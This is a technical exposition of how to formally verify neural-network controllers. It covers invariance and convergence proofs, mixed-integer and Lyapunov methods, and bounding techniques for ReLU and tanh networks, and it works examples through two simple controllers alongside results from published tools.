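A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 instances for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while most tools could not prove anything about the 275-parameter drone network. Verification is NP-complete, but that does not make every network that encodes a logic puzzle hard to verify. The competition included 100 such networks, encoding random puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

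A narrow margin is a more reliable sign that a limit will be hard to prove. For Controller A, interval arithmetic can prove a limit of 1.7, but a limit of 1.2 needs the triangle relaxation and a limit of 1.05 needs a split. The robot-arm region that took 36,372 branches had the smallest margin of all 3,068 regions. The quantity that had to stay negative came within 0.00005 of zero, and the region's 11 slanted facets also made the box a poor fit. Accepting a slightly looser limit may therefore save a great deal of computation.

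The number of unstable units also matters, because each one adds slack to the relaxation and may need a split. Li and Nguyen's Relusplitter benchmark exploits this by replacing stable units with unstable ones without changing the network's function. For example, a ReLU unit whose input s always lies between 1 and 3 outputs s. The expression 2 + ReLU(s - 2) - ReLU(2 - s) also equals s, but it contains two unstable units. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances in the benchmark, and PyRAT solved 94. Enlarging the query set also makes more units unstable, because more of their inputs change sign within it.

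How a network was trained can affect how hard it is to verify more than its size does. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each, allowing 1,000 seconds per property. About 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out. Of two networks trained to tolerate small changes to the image, the wider timed out on 14.3% of properties and the narrower on 6.6%. Two networks trained to tolerate changes four times as large both timed out on about 1.3%, although one was wider than the other.

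## Proving that the closed loop stays safe and settles

A controller can stay within its actuator's limits and still drive the plant into an unsafe state. For example, if the sign of Controller A's output is reversed, the output still stays in [-1, 1] but pushes the state away from zero. A proof about the closed loop therefore has to bound the next state, and a tight bound requires tracking which control input goes with each state.

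For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with x in [-2, 2], the term 1.2x lies in [-2.4, 2.4]. The bound on the next state then depends on what we use about u:

| Information about Controller A | Bound on the next state |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds, u between -1.6 and 1.6 | ±4.0 |
| Exact range, u between -1 and 1 | ±3.4 |
| The formula for u in each region | ±1.4 |

The ±4.0 and ±3.4 bounds allow for a state of 2 together with a positive input, although Controller A outputs -1 there. Substituting the formula for u excludes such pairs. For x between -1.25 and 1.25, the next state is 1.2x - 0.8x = 0.4x, which lies within ±0.5. For x between 1.25 and 2, it is 1.2x - 1, which runs from 0.5 to 1.4. By symmetry, it runs from -1.4 to -0.5 for x between -2 and -1.25. Every state in [-2, 2] therefore moves into [-1.4, 1.4]. Since that interval lies inside [-2, 2], the same argument applies at every later step,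 which proves that [-2, 2] is invariant.

### Convergence under Controller A

Applying the formulas again gives the exact set of states the plant can occupy after each step: ±1.4, then ±0.68, then ±0.272. From ±0.68 onwards, every state is in the middle region, where each step multiplies it by 0.4, so the state converges to zero.

The Lyapunov function V(x) = |x| gives the same conclusion without following the sets. Each step multiplies V by 0.4 in the middle region and by 1.2 - 1/|x| in the outer regions. The second factor is largest at the ends of the interval, where it is 0.7. After k steps the state is therefore within 2 × 0.7ᵏ of zero.

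The formula also gives the exact basin, the set of all starting states that converge. The ratio 1.2 - 1/|x| is below 1 exactly when |x| < 5. At x = 5 the input of -1 cancels the growth, so the state stays at 5 forever, and from 5.1 it moves to 5.12 and keeps growing. The interval [-5, 5] is therefore invariant even though its endpoints never converge, so proving invariance does not prove that the state settles, which needs a separate proof.

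The modified Controller A, with its narrow spike, fails both the safety and settling requirements. The set [-2, 2] is no longer invariant, because the spike sends one state to 2.40. That trajectory then returns to the set, passing through 1.88, 1.26 and 0.51 on its way to zero. But the spike also creates a new resting point at about x = 1.0056, where the input exactly balances the plant's growth. A plant that starts there stays there instead of settling to zero, so V = |x| does not decrease and fails the Lyapunov test.

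### Images of polytopes

The calculation for Controller A also works for any linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu. If the controller's formula on a region is u = Kx + c, the next state is (A + BK)x + Bc. This is affine in x, so it maps the part of the query set in that region onto another polytope. The union of these polytopes is the exact reachable set after one step. If the plant is piecewise affine, with different matrices in different modes, the engineer first cuts each region along the boundaries between modes.

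Each new polytope must be cut along the region boundaries again before the next step. With r regions, k steps can produce up to rᵏ polytopes. For Controller A on [-2, 2], the two-step formula has five pieces, and later steps add none because every state is by then in the middle region. A loop that keeps spreading states across boundaries needs much more computation to analyse, as in Vincent and Schwager's ten-step oscillator prediction.

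Many tools limit this growth by enclosing the union in a single box or other simple shape. The enclosure is sound, but the extra states it adds are carried into the next step, so the error can build up. If we ignore the link between state and input, Controller A's bound grows from ±3.4 to ±5.08 and keeps growing, although the true states converge to zero.

### Invariance and convergence by mixed-integer programming

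To prove that a set is invariant, the engineer only has to check one time step. If the set is a polytope described by the inequalities Cx ≤ c, the engineer maximises each row of C times the next state over the whole set. The set is invariant if no maximum exceeds its limit in c. With a list of regions, this takes one LP for each inequality in each region. Without a list, the engineer can add the plant equation to the MILP encoding of the network and solve one MILP per inequality, as Karg and Lucia do.

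The engineer proves convergence by joining several copies of the network and plant in one MILP. Near the target the network is a single affine formula, so the closed loop is linear there if the formula's constant term is zero. The loop settles if every eigenvalue of A + BK has magnitude below 1, because repeated multiplication by A + BK then shrinks the state. The engineer then chooses an invariant polytope around the target on which this formula holds, and proves that every starting state reaches it within k steps. For Controller A, k = 2 is enough.

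Karg and Lucia tested the method on a plant with two states and a network with one hidden layer of ten units, followed by two units that clip the output. They needed one step to prove that a ten-sided starting set was invariant, and six to prove that every trajectory from it converges. They give no solve times. They call the plant a double integrator, but the matrix they print rotates the state by one radian per step without stretching it. Such a plant doesn't diverge even without control, so the example is easier than an unstable plant of the same size.

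The trained network did not drive the plant exactly to the target, so Karg and Lucia proved convergence for a corrected version. They changed only the output layer, as little as possible, so that the network matched the optimal linear controller near the target. This left the region boundaries unchanged, because they depend only on the hidden layers.

### A boundary test for continuous time

Many plant models are differential equations, ẋ = Ax + Bu, where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. These models have no next state to bound, but a trajectory can leave a set only by crossing its boundary. By Nagumo's theorem, a polytope is invariant exactly when ẋ points inward or along the boundary at every boundary point.

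*Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) turns this into a finite test for ReLU controllers. The test requires cᵀẋ ≤ 0 everywhere on each facet of the safe set, where c is the facet's outward direction. Within one region of the network, ẋ is an affine function of the state, so the largest value of cᵀẋ on that part of the facet occurs at a corner. It is enough to check the corners, and regions that don't touch the boundary can be skipped. For an obstacle inside the safe set, the inequality is reversed.

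In one dimension, the boundary of an interval is two points. For the plant ẋ = 0.2x + u with Controller A, ẋ is -0.6 at x = 2 and 0.6 at x = -2. Both velocities point inward, so [-2, 2] is invariant.

Jouret and colleagues measured running times on a 2016 laptop. For a robot moving in a plane with two obstacles, a network with two hidden layers of 16 units each had 125 regions, and the run took 28 seconds. With 256 units per layer, the network had 1,835 regions and the run took 76 minutes. They also tested a chain of wagons joined by springs, using networks with two hidden layers of eight units each. Going from two state variables to eight raised the number of regions from 37 to 8,120 and the running time from 6 seconds to 27 minutes.

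The wagon experiments show only how fast the test runs. In the set being tested, each wagon's position lies between 0 and 1 and its speed is at most its position. A wagon at position 1 moving outward at speed 1 leaves this set whatever the controller does, so no network could pass the test. An engineer has to start from a set that some controller could keep invariant, which usually means removing states in which the system is already moving too fast towards the boundary.

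### Searching for a Lyapunov function

With several state variables, guessing a Lyapunov function is harder. A common choice is the quadratic function V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive for every nonzero x. For any given state, requiring V to fall at the next step gives a linear inequality in the entries of P, so each state tested rules out some candidates.

Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use this to search for P in rounds:

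1. A learner picks a matrix P near the centre of the remaining candidates.
2. A verifier maximises V(x⁺) - V(x) over the query set, using the MILP encoding of the network with a quadratic objective.
3. If the maximum is negative, V is a Lyapunov function and the search ends. Otherwise, the state that attains the maximum is a counterexample, and its inequality goes to the learner for the next round.

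Picking P near the centre of the set of candidates ensures that each counterexample removes a substantial share of them. If the set of valid matrices contains a ball of radius ε, the number of rounds is at most proportional to n³/ε², where n is the number of state variables. If no valid matrix exists, the search may never end.

The verifier has to leave out a small box around the target, because V cannot fall at the target itself. Chen and colleagues choose a box on which the closed loop is linear and check the loop's eigenvalues separately. If V is quadratic and falls on the surface of the box, it also falls everywhere inside except at the target. Because the loop is linear there, halving a state also halves the next state, so V(x⁺) - V(x) shrinks to a quarter but keeps its sign.

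They trained two ReLU networks to imitate MPC controllers, one for an unstable linear plant and one for a pendulum that can hit an elastic wall. The pendulum model is piecewise affine, with one mode for contact and one for free motion. Both plants have two state variables. The search used a reference set taken from the original MPC controller, scaled down where necessary:

| Plant | Hidden layers | Form of V | Largest scale that worked | Rounds | Solver time |
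|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3 of 10 units | Quadratic | 0.89 | 10 | 9.8 s |
| Linear | 3 of 10 units | Piecewise quadratic | 1.0 | 5 | 51.4 s |
| Pendulum | 2 of 20 units | Quadratic | 0.81 | 10 | 9.9 s |
| Pendulum | 2 of 20 units | Piecewise quadratic | 1.0 | 9 | 124.2 s |

The piecewise quadratic version applies a quadratic formula to the current and next states together. It can fit the closed loop better because it changes form wherever the loop does, but the verifier has to model two steps.

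Even at a scale of 1.0, Chen and colleagues guarantee convergence only from the largest set of the form V(x) ≤ α that fits inside the reference set. V falls at every state in the reference set, but a trajectory could still leave it and reach states where nobody has checked that V falls. A trajectory that starts in the smaller set cannot leave that set, because V would have to rise.

### Starting from the MPC controller's proof

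When a network imitates an MPC controller, the optimal cost J*(x) that the controller computes for each state x may already serve as a Lyapunov function, because it normally falls along the controller's own trajectories. Schwan and colleagues check whether it still falls when the network supplies the inputs. J* is the result of an optimisation problem, but its optimality conditions can be encoded in a mixed-integer program with a quadratic objective and extra 0-or-1 variables for the constraints.

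Their plant is a power converter with two states, current and voltage. They proved stability for a small piecewise-affine controller even though its output differed from the MPC output by as much as 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, they could compute only an outer approximation of the set of starting states covered by the proof. That approximation contains the whole set and possibly other states, so an engineer cannot use it to show that a particular starting state is safe.

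Their other method needs only a MILP, and it gives a definite set of starting states. They designed an MPC controller to tolerate any input error up to 0.1, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units to imitate it. The MILP showed that the two controllers' outputs differ by at most 0.073. This is within the tolerance, so the MPC controller's guarantee also holds for the network, from every state where the MPC optimisation problem has a solution. The guarantee is weaker, though, because it shows convergence only to a small set around the target.

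An earlier method by Fabiani and Goulart proves exact convergence by showing that the error and its slope are both small enough. In a two-state example, Schwan and colleagues found that the error had to be below 0.001 and its slope below 0.0436. None of the trained networks met the error limit, and the slopes of their errors were generally orders of magnitude too large. A direct check of J* proved convergence for many of the same networks, including some with very few units. Computing the largest error took exponentially longer as networks grew, and for the larger ones it was slower than checking J*.

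### What changes with a nonlinear plant

All these methods require the closed loop to be affine on each region, which is not true of most physical plants. A pendulum's acceleration, for example, depends on the sine of its angle, so the closed loop is curved even on a region where the ReLU controller's input is Kx + c. The image of a polytope then has curved sides, and an LP no longer finds the exact maximum. Using smaller regions reduces the effect of the curvature but never removes it.

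Hyperlyve uses the plant's original equations instead of a piecewise-affine model. A proof for such a model would apply to the plant only with a bound on the modelling error. Hyperlyve lists the regions of the network that serves as the Lyapunov function V, and the controller is part of the dynamics ẋ = f(x). On each region V is affine, so its gradient ∇V is constant, and any curvature in V's rate of change, ∇V·f(x), comes from f.

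Yarbrough and colleagues test V for three conditions. V must be zero at the target and positive at every other corner of every region. The corner check makes V positive everywhere else because an affine function on a polytope has its minimum at a corner. The third condition is that ∇V·f(x) must be negative throughout each region. Hyperlyve checks this by branch and bound, using affine upper bounds that LPs tighten over the region. If any condition fails, the states where it failed go into the training data for a new V.

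As an example, Controller B gives the curved loop ẋ = 0.2x - tanh(0.8x), which can be tested with V = |x|, the ReLU network ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x). For positive x the gradient of V is 1, so the test requires 0.2x - tanh(0.8x) < 0. This expression curves upward for positive x, so between 0 and 2 it lies below the straight line joining its end values, 0 and about -0.52, and is therefore negative for 0 < x ≤ 2. By symmetry, the test also holds for negative x down to -2, so every state in [-2, 2] converges to zero.

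The value of 0 at the target causes numerical problems because no bound can stay strictly negative all the way to the target. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude a box that extends 10⁻⁶ from the target in each direction. The tools they compare exclude regions with radii from about 10⁻⁴ to 0.1. Convergence inside the excluded box needs a separate argument, such as the eigenvalue test.

They also prove that checking whether V is positive and checking whether it decreases are both co-NP-complete, as is proving a ReLU network safe. Checking that V decreases is hard even on a single region, because f may be quadratic and maximizing a quadratic function over a polytope is NP-hard. The proof that these problems are in co-NP assumes that a computer can check a counterexample exactly in polynomial time. This is reasonable for quadratic dynamics, but with tanh in the loop it depends on open questions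 about comparing exponentials exactly.

### How Hyperlyve performed

The table gives the time in seconds to verify a valid V, including the time Hyperlyve takes to list its regions. The competing tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, treated the whole domain as one problem and ran on a GPU, while Hyperlyve used a 64-core processor.

| System | States | Neural controller | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
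|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system | 2 | None | 9.8 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 2 tanh layers of 6 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | None | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Robot arm | 4 | 4 tanh layers of 64 | Over 1 hour | Over 1 hour | 143.2 |
| Epidemic model | 6 | None | 21.8 | Over 1 hour | 3.4 |
| Epidemic model | 7 to 10 | None | Over 1 hour | Over 1 hour | 3.2 to 3.3 |

Only the pendulum and the robot arm have neural controllers. The arm is the more impressive result, because training and verifying its Lyapunov function took 53 minutes in total and none of three competing methods produced a usable certificate for it. When given a V for the arm that failed in a single region, Hyperlyve found the failure in 13 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes and Vibecheck ran out of time.

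Yarbrough and colleagues describe the result as stability throughout the given domain, but the tests don't check that trajectories stay in it. The polynomial system is ẋ₁ = -x₁ + x₁x₂ and ẋ₂ = -x₂, on a box where both variables lie between -10 and 10. At the corner (10, 10), x₁ grows at a rate of 90, so the trajectory leaves the box at once, and x₁ reaches about 8,100 before it falls. This system is known to converge from every starting state, so the conclusion is true, but a V checked only on the box does not prove it. As with the quadratic functions, the proof covers only the states with V(x) ≤ α, where α is small enough that this set fits inside the box. Two of the three competing methods certify such a set, so their smaller certified regions are not necessarily a weakness. The epidemic model does not have this problem, because its equations keep every infection level between 0 and 1.

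The theory also assumes that f has a continuous derivative, but a ReLU controller's kinks usually make this false. The proof uses this assumption to rule out trajectories that circle forever along the boundaries between regions of V. A slightly stronger test would make the assumption unnecessary, so the method would also work for ReLU controllers. The test would require ∇V·f(x) to be negative on each region, including its boundary. V would then fall at boundary points too, because the direction of motion there leads into or along one of the neighbouring regions.

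### Separating the physics from the network

Some physical systems already have safety proofs in differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for programs that interact with differential equations. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reuses such proofs for neural controllers. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which control inputs are acceptable in each state. Someone first proves, with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that the plant stays safe forever under any controller that follows the rule. A network verifier then checks that the network follows it. This check involves only the network's inputs and outputs, so the verifier never has to handle a differential equation.

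For x⁺ = 1.2x + u, an envelope could allow exactly the inputs that keep the next state in [-2, 2]. Checking that Controller A stays within this envelope is then the same calculation as the invariance proof.

Teuber and colleagues use a car approaching a slower one as their running example. Let p be the gap, v the closing speed, B the strongest braking and T the longest time between decisions. Stopping the approach takes a distance of v²/(2B). Keeping the same speed until the next decision is therefore safe if

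p - vT > v²/(2B).

The network may maintain the car's speed only in states that satisfy this inequality. In all other states where a collision is still avoidable, it must brake. States where even full braking would be too late don't need checking, because the envelope prevents the car from reaching them.

Standard network verifiers cannot handle the term v² because they accept only linear conditions. A second component, Mosaic, uses approximations to break the condition into simpler linear queries, and uses exact reasoning where these produce a possible counterexample. This combination is sound and complete for piecewise-affine networks and polynomial conditions. VerSAILLE's theory also covers sigmoid networks, but the implementation handles only ReLU. On a benchmark in which aircraft climb or descend to avoid collisions, the implementation proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios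 and listed all the regions with counterexamples in others.

This approach works well where engineers understand the physics well enough to write an envelope. It proves safety but not convergence, so a network that lets the car fall further and further behind could still satisfy the rule. A network that breaks the rule may still be safe, since an envelope can forbid harmless inputs.

### The number of steps

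Without an invariant set or an envelope, an engineer can follow the reachable sets for a fixed number of steps, but the resulting proof says nothing about later ones. Bournez and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether a ReLU network, applied repeatedly to its own output, can reach a bad set from a given polytope. The answer depends on how the question limits the number of steps:

- If the limit counts towards the size of the question as if written in tally marks, the problem is NP-complete. Joining the copies of the network gives one deeper network of manageable size, so the problem is no harder in principle than verifying a single network.
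- If the limit is an ordinary number, the problem is NEXP-complete. A limit of one million takes only seven digits to write, but the joined network has a million copies. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially longer than the question, and it provably contains problems outside NP.
- With no limit, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every case correctly.

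The undecidable case arises because a piecewise-affine function, applied repeatedly, can simulate a computer. The digits of the state act as memory, and the region containing the state determines the next instruction. An algorithm that could always decide whether the loop ever reaches a bad state could therefore also decide whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

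An invariant set avoids the search because checking it takes only one step. For Controller A, a trajectory from x = 4.9 takes 20 steps to reach the middle region, and one from 4.999 takes 46. No fixed number of steps is enough for every starting state in the basin, but the one-step calculation with V = |x| covers them all.

The search for an invariant set can fail even when the loop is safe, because some safe loops have no invariant set that is a union of polytopes with rational coordinates. If every safe loop had one, a computer could decide safety by checking every such union for invariance while also searching for an unsafe trajectory one step at a time. One of the two searches would always succeed, which is impossible because the problem is undecidable. An engineer may still be able to prove that one of these loops is safe for a limited number of steps, which is enough for a task with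 a definite end, such as docking a spacecraft.

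## Verifying tanh and sigmoid controllers with guaranteed bounds

A tanh or sigmoid network has no affine pieces to list, so a verifier encloses each activation curve in simpler constraints. This is sound but usually not complete, because a violation found inside the enclosure may be one the network never produces. Controller B, u = -tanh(0.8x), is a good test of how loose each kind of enclosure is, because the exact answer is already known from calculus. From any state in [-2, 2], the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u moves to a state within ±1.478.

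### Straight segments with a proved error

The most direct method joins points on the activation curve with straight segments and bounds the gap between the segments and the curve. This gives a PWA abstraction, a piecewise-affine function with a proved bound on its distance from the true network.

The bound on the gap has a short proof. Let σ be the activation function, and let p be the straight line that joins its values at s = a and s = b, a distance h apart. For any point s between a and b, choose the constant C so that

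r(w) = σ(w) - p(w) - C(w - a)(w - b)

is zero at w = s. It is also zero at a and b. If a smooth function has three zeros, its second derivative is zero somewhere between them, so σ''(ξ) = 2C for some ξ in the segment. Therefore

σ(s) - p(s) = σ''(ξ)(s - a)(s - b)/2.

The product (s - a)(b - s) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4, so the error is at most

h² · max|σ''| / 8.

For tanh, σ'' = -2T(1 - T²) with T = tanh(s). Its absolute value is largest at T = ±1/√3, where it is 4/(3√3), about 0.770. Dividing [-3, 3] into n equal segments gives h = 6/n and an error of at most 3.464/n². Keeping the error within 0.01 therefore takes 19 segments, and keeping it within 0.0001 takes 187. Using longer segments where the curve is nearly straight would reduce the 187 to about 110.

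Tools built for ReLU networks can then handle most of the verification. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) proves that any continuous function of one variable with k affine pieces is a constant plus a weighted sum of k ReLUs. The abstraction is therefore a ReLU network with one extra variable per original unit, which the solver can set to any value within the error bound. This network can be large. A controller with 40 tanh units, each approximated by 187 segments, becomes a network with 7,480 ReLUs.

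#### Controller B as Controller A plus an error

Controller A, which clips -0.8x to [-1, 1], is already a three-piece abstraction of Controller B. The gap between clipping and tanh grows until s = 1 and then shrinks, so it is never more than 1 - tanh(1), about 0.2384. We can therefore treat Controller B as Controller A plus an unknown error no larger than this bound.

Controller A takes every state in [-2, 2] to a state within ±1.4. With the error added, the next state lies within ±1.638, so [-2, 2] is invariant under Controller B too. Three pieces are enough for this proof, although the bound is looser than the true ±1.478.

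Convergence is harder to prove. In the middle region, the bound on the next state is

|x⁺| ≤ 0.4|x| + 0.2384,

which guarantees a decrease only while |x| is above 0.2384/0.6, about 0.397. The proof therefore shows that the state approaches the interval [-0.397, 0.397] and says nothing about what happens inside it. More segments shrink the interval in proportion to the error but never reduce it to zero. The same thing happened with the MPC controller designed to tolerate input errors, whose guarantee covered convergence only to a small set around the target.

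#### Dividing a budget of segments among the units

In a larger network, an error in one unit changes the inputs to every later layer. Suppose a unit's curve is nowhere steeper than Λ and its abstraction has error e. If its input is off by δ, its output is off by at most e + Λδ. For tanh, Λ is at most 1. Applying this rule layer by layer bounds the network's output error by a weighted sum of the units' errors, where each weight measures how much that unit can affect the output.

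Giving every unit the same number of segments is therefore inefficient. Suppose two tanh units with output weights 10 and 1 both receive inputs in [-3, 3] and share 20 segments. Giving 14 segments to the first unit and 6 to the second reduces the error bound from 0.381, its value with 10 segments each, to 0.273.

Schwartz and colleagues automate this choice. For each unit, they use a dynamic program that Richard Bellman published in 1961. To find the smallest error possible with q segments, the program tries every end point for the first segment and looks up the smallest error for the rest of the interval with q - 1 segments. One run produces a table of the smallest error for every number of segments up to a maximum. They then choose one entry from each unit's table to minimise the weighted error while keeping the total number of segments within budget. This is a version of the knapsack problem,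 which is NP-complete in general but manageable here because segment counts are small whole numbers.

Tests of the method used Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which training gives each unit its own activation curve. With an average of five segments per unit, the optimised division gave narrower output bounds than an equal division on ten of 13 networks, wider bounds on two and the same on one. The largest improvement was about 31%. On the two networks with wider bounds, plain interval arithmetic also gave narrower bounds than the optimised division. Intersecting the bounds from these two methods would avoid this, since both are meant to contain the true outputs. A fourteenth network, with 53,200 parameters, timed out for all but the smallest budgets.

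The method also applies to tanh networks, but Schwartz and colleagues did not test any. The gains might be smaller there, because every unit has the same curve and only the input ranges and weights differ. In their experiments, they measured each unit's error at 1,000 grid points and left out the correction for the gaps between points. The correction appeared negligible in the cases they checked by hand, but a safety proof would need it.

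### Lines above and below the curve

Linear bound propagation, which α,β-CROWN uses for ReLU networks, needs only one line above each activation curve and one below. If a unit's input lies between L and U with L ≥ 0, tanh is concave over that range, so the chord from L to U is a valid lower line and the tangent at any point between them is a valid upper line. If U ≤ 0, tanh is convex over the range, so the chord is a valid upper line and the tangent is a valid lower line.

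If L is negative and U is positive, the curve bends both ways. The upper line then starts on the curve at L and touches it at a point d > 0 where

(tanh(d) - tanh(L)) / (d - L) = 1 - tanh²(d).

The left side is the slope of the line and the right side is the slope of the curve. If d would lie beyond U, the upper line is the chord from L to U. The lower line follows in the same way from the other end.

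Controller B's unit receives s = 0.8x, which lies in [-1.6, 1.6]. The upper line touches the curve at d ≈ 0.662, and the bounds are

0.6637s - 0.1404 ≤ tanh(s) ≤ 0.6637s + 0.1404.

These lines bound the control input by ±1.202, which is looser than the exact range of ±0.922 from interval arithmetic. But they also preserve the input's dependence on the state. Substituting them into the plant equation puts the next state between 0.669x - 0.1404 and 0.669x + 0.1404. At x = 2 the upper bound is 1.478, which is exact apart from rounding because the lower line meets the curve at s = 1.6. Using only the input's range would bound the next state by ±3.322, which is too loose to prove invariance.

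#### Splitting a smooth unit

When the lines are too loose, the verifier can split a unit's input range and draw new lines on each part. Splitting a ReLU's range at zero makes the lines exact on both sides, but splitting a tanh unit's range always leaves a gap. For Controller B, the vertical gap between the lines is 0.281. Splitting at zero and using the tangent at each midpoint reduces the largest gap to 0.217, and halving both parts reduces it to 0.058. Each further halving divides the gap by about four. A property with a positive margin therefore needs only finitely many splits, but the verifier may never settle one that holds with exact equality.

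*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents such a splitting method, GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. GenBaB has to choose both which unit to split and where to split it. To choose where, it computes in advance which point leaves the least total area between the lines, and stores the results in a lookup table indexed by L and U. Building the table for a tanh network took 55 seconds, and the table is reused for every later query on that network.

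GenBaB chooses which unit to split by estimating how much each possible split would improve the final bound. Recomputing the bounds for every candidate would take too long. The first pass through the network already bounded each unit's input between two linear functions of the network's inputs, so GenBaB substitutes these functions directly and skips the layers in between.

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB mainly on image classifiers, where the task was to prove that small changes to an image cannot change its label. On four tanh networks for handwritten digits, with 100 images each, splitting raised the number of proofs from 264 to 277. An attack that searches for counterexamples failed on 385 of the 400, so 108 cases remained unsettled. Shi and colleagues attribute the small gains on some of these networks to initial bounds that were too loose.

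Splitting helped more on networks trained to resist such attacks. For a tanh network with four layers of 100 units, it raised the number of cases proved from 25 to 49, out of 100 that the simplest linear bounds had failed to prove. Choosing the unit well mattered much more than choosing the split point. With every split at the midpoint, an older rule for choosing units gave 34 proofs and the new rule gave 48. Taking split points from the lookup table instead added one more. Depth remains a problem, since on a network with six layers of 100 units the full method proved only ten cases, up from six without splitting.

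These classifiers have hundreds or thousands of inputs, whereas a controller may have six. The test closest to an engineering system used a network that plans power generation for an electricity grid, and the properties to be verified included the grid's sine and product terms. Linear bounds alone proved 16 of the 23 properties, splitting proved another six, and one had a counterexample.

The experiments also exposed unsound results from an earlier method, which had reported 96 proofs out of 100 for one sigmoid network. Shi and colleagues' attack showed that at most 92 could be true, so at least four of the reported proofs must be wrong.

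#### When the certificate is smooth too

A smooth network can also serve as the safety certificate, for example as a control barrier function B(x). This function is at least zero on a set of safe states, and from every state in that set some allowed input keeps the trajectory inside. For a continuous-time plant, the condition on the trajectory involves the gradient of B. That gradient is constant on each region if B is a ReLU network, but it varies everywhere if B is a tanh network, so the verifier has to compute bounds on it as well.

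Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, do this with linear bounds. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of matrices, one for each layer, whose entries depend on the activation slopes. A product of two varying numbers p and q isn't linear, but if p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, then (p - p₀)(q - q₀) cannot be negative. Rearranging gives

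pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p - p₀q₀,

and the right-hand side is linear in p and q. Upper bounds come from similar inequalities.

The method combines the gradient bounds with linear bounds on the plant. It divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents and splits these further where the result is inconclusive. It applies to nonlinear plants of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, and it handled larger networks than the logic solvers that earlier work used for smooth certificates.

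### Sector bounds and convergence to zero

The constant terms in these lines cause the same difficulty near the target as the clipping error did. With the lines for [-2, 2], Controller B's state provably decreases only down to about 0.424. Recomputing the lines on each smaller set tightens the bound, but the bound doesn't reach zero in any finite number of steps.

A sector bound avoids this by using two lines through the origin, so the enclosure closes to a single point at s = 0. Because tanh bends downwards for positive s, the ratio tanh(s)/s falls as s grows, and by symmetry it depends only on |s|. On [-1.6, 1.6] it is therefore smallest at the ends, where it is tanh(1.6)/1.6 ≈ 0.576, and it approaches 1 at zero. So tanh(s) = ks for some k between 0.576 and 1, and the closed loop is

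x⁺ = (1.2 - 0.8k)x.

The factor in brackets lies between 0.4 and about 0.739. Every step therefore multiplies the distance from zero by at most about 0.739, so every state in [-2, 2] converges to zero.

For this one-unit controller, the sector argument gives the exact basin. The factor is below 1 as long as k > 0.25, and tanh(0.8x)/(0.8x) falls to 0.25 at |x| ≈ 4.997. The control input balances the plant's growth at the same point, so states beyond it don't converge. The corresponding limit for Controller A was 5.

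| Enclosure of Controller B on [-2, 2] | Bound on the next state | Convergence proved |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the input only | ±3.322 | None |
| Clipping with error 0.2384 | ±1.638 | To within 0.397 of zero |
| One pair of lines | ±1.478 | To within 0.424 of zero |
| Sector with slopes 0 and 1 | ±2.4 | None |
| Sector with slopes 0.576 and 1 | ±1.478 | To zero |

The sector with slopes 0 and 1 holds for tanh at every input, but it allows k = 0, which means no control. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Rational Neural Network Controllers*, criticise recent design methods for using this sector without first bounding the units' inputs. The input ranges are not yet known while the weights are being chosen, but they are known for a finished controller, so using the narrower sector they give takes little extra work.

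With several units, the proof usually treats each unit's k as independent, which can allow combinations that never occur. For example, tanh(s) - tanh(s) is always zero, but separate sectors allow it a magnitude up to 0.424|s| when |s| ≤ 1.6. One remedy is to use sectors only near the target. By the clipping argument, Controller B's state is within 0.4 of zero after nine steps. On that smaller interval k is at least 0.967, so each further step multiplies the state by less than 0.43.

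#### Sums of squares

For systems with more states, an optimiser can search for a Lyapunov function using the sector conditions. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares cannot be negative, and finding such a sum is a semidefinite program, a convex problem for which good solvers exist. Controller B needs only one line of algebra. Write φ for tanh(0.8x) and take V(x) = x². Then

x² - (1.2x - φ)² = 2(φ - 0.46x)(0.8x - φ) + (φ - 0.06x)² + 0.2924x².

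The left side is how much V falls in one step. On [-2, 2], φ lies between 0.46x and 0.8x, so the product on the right is never negative, and V falls by at least 0.2924x². Expanding both sides confirms the identity, so anyone can check the certificate without rerunning the optimiser.

Newton and Papachristodoulou propose replacing tanh itself with the rational function 4s/(s² + 4). Its output φ satisfies the polynomial equation φ(s² + 4) = 4s exactly, so a sum-of-squares proof needs no enclosure of the activation. However, the replacement defines a different controller, because it peaks at s = 2 and then falls towards zero, whereas tanh keeps rising towards 1. Making this change in Controller B shrinks the basin from |x| < 4.997 to |x| < 4.33. The method is therefore better suited to designing a new controller than to certifying an existing tanh network.

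### Treating the network as a dynamical system

Nonlinear plants need another approach, because the physics is curved as well as the network. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, use the fact that the sigmoid solves a quadratic differential equation. Its slope is σ(1 - σ), so for a fixed input s, the function g(t) = σ(st) satisfies

dg/dt = s·g(1 - g), with g(0) = 1/2.

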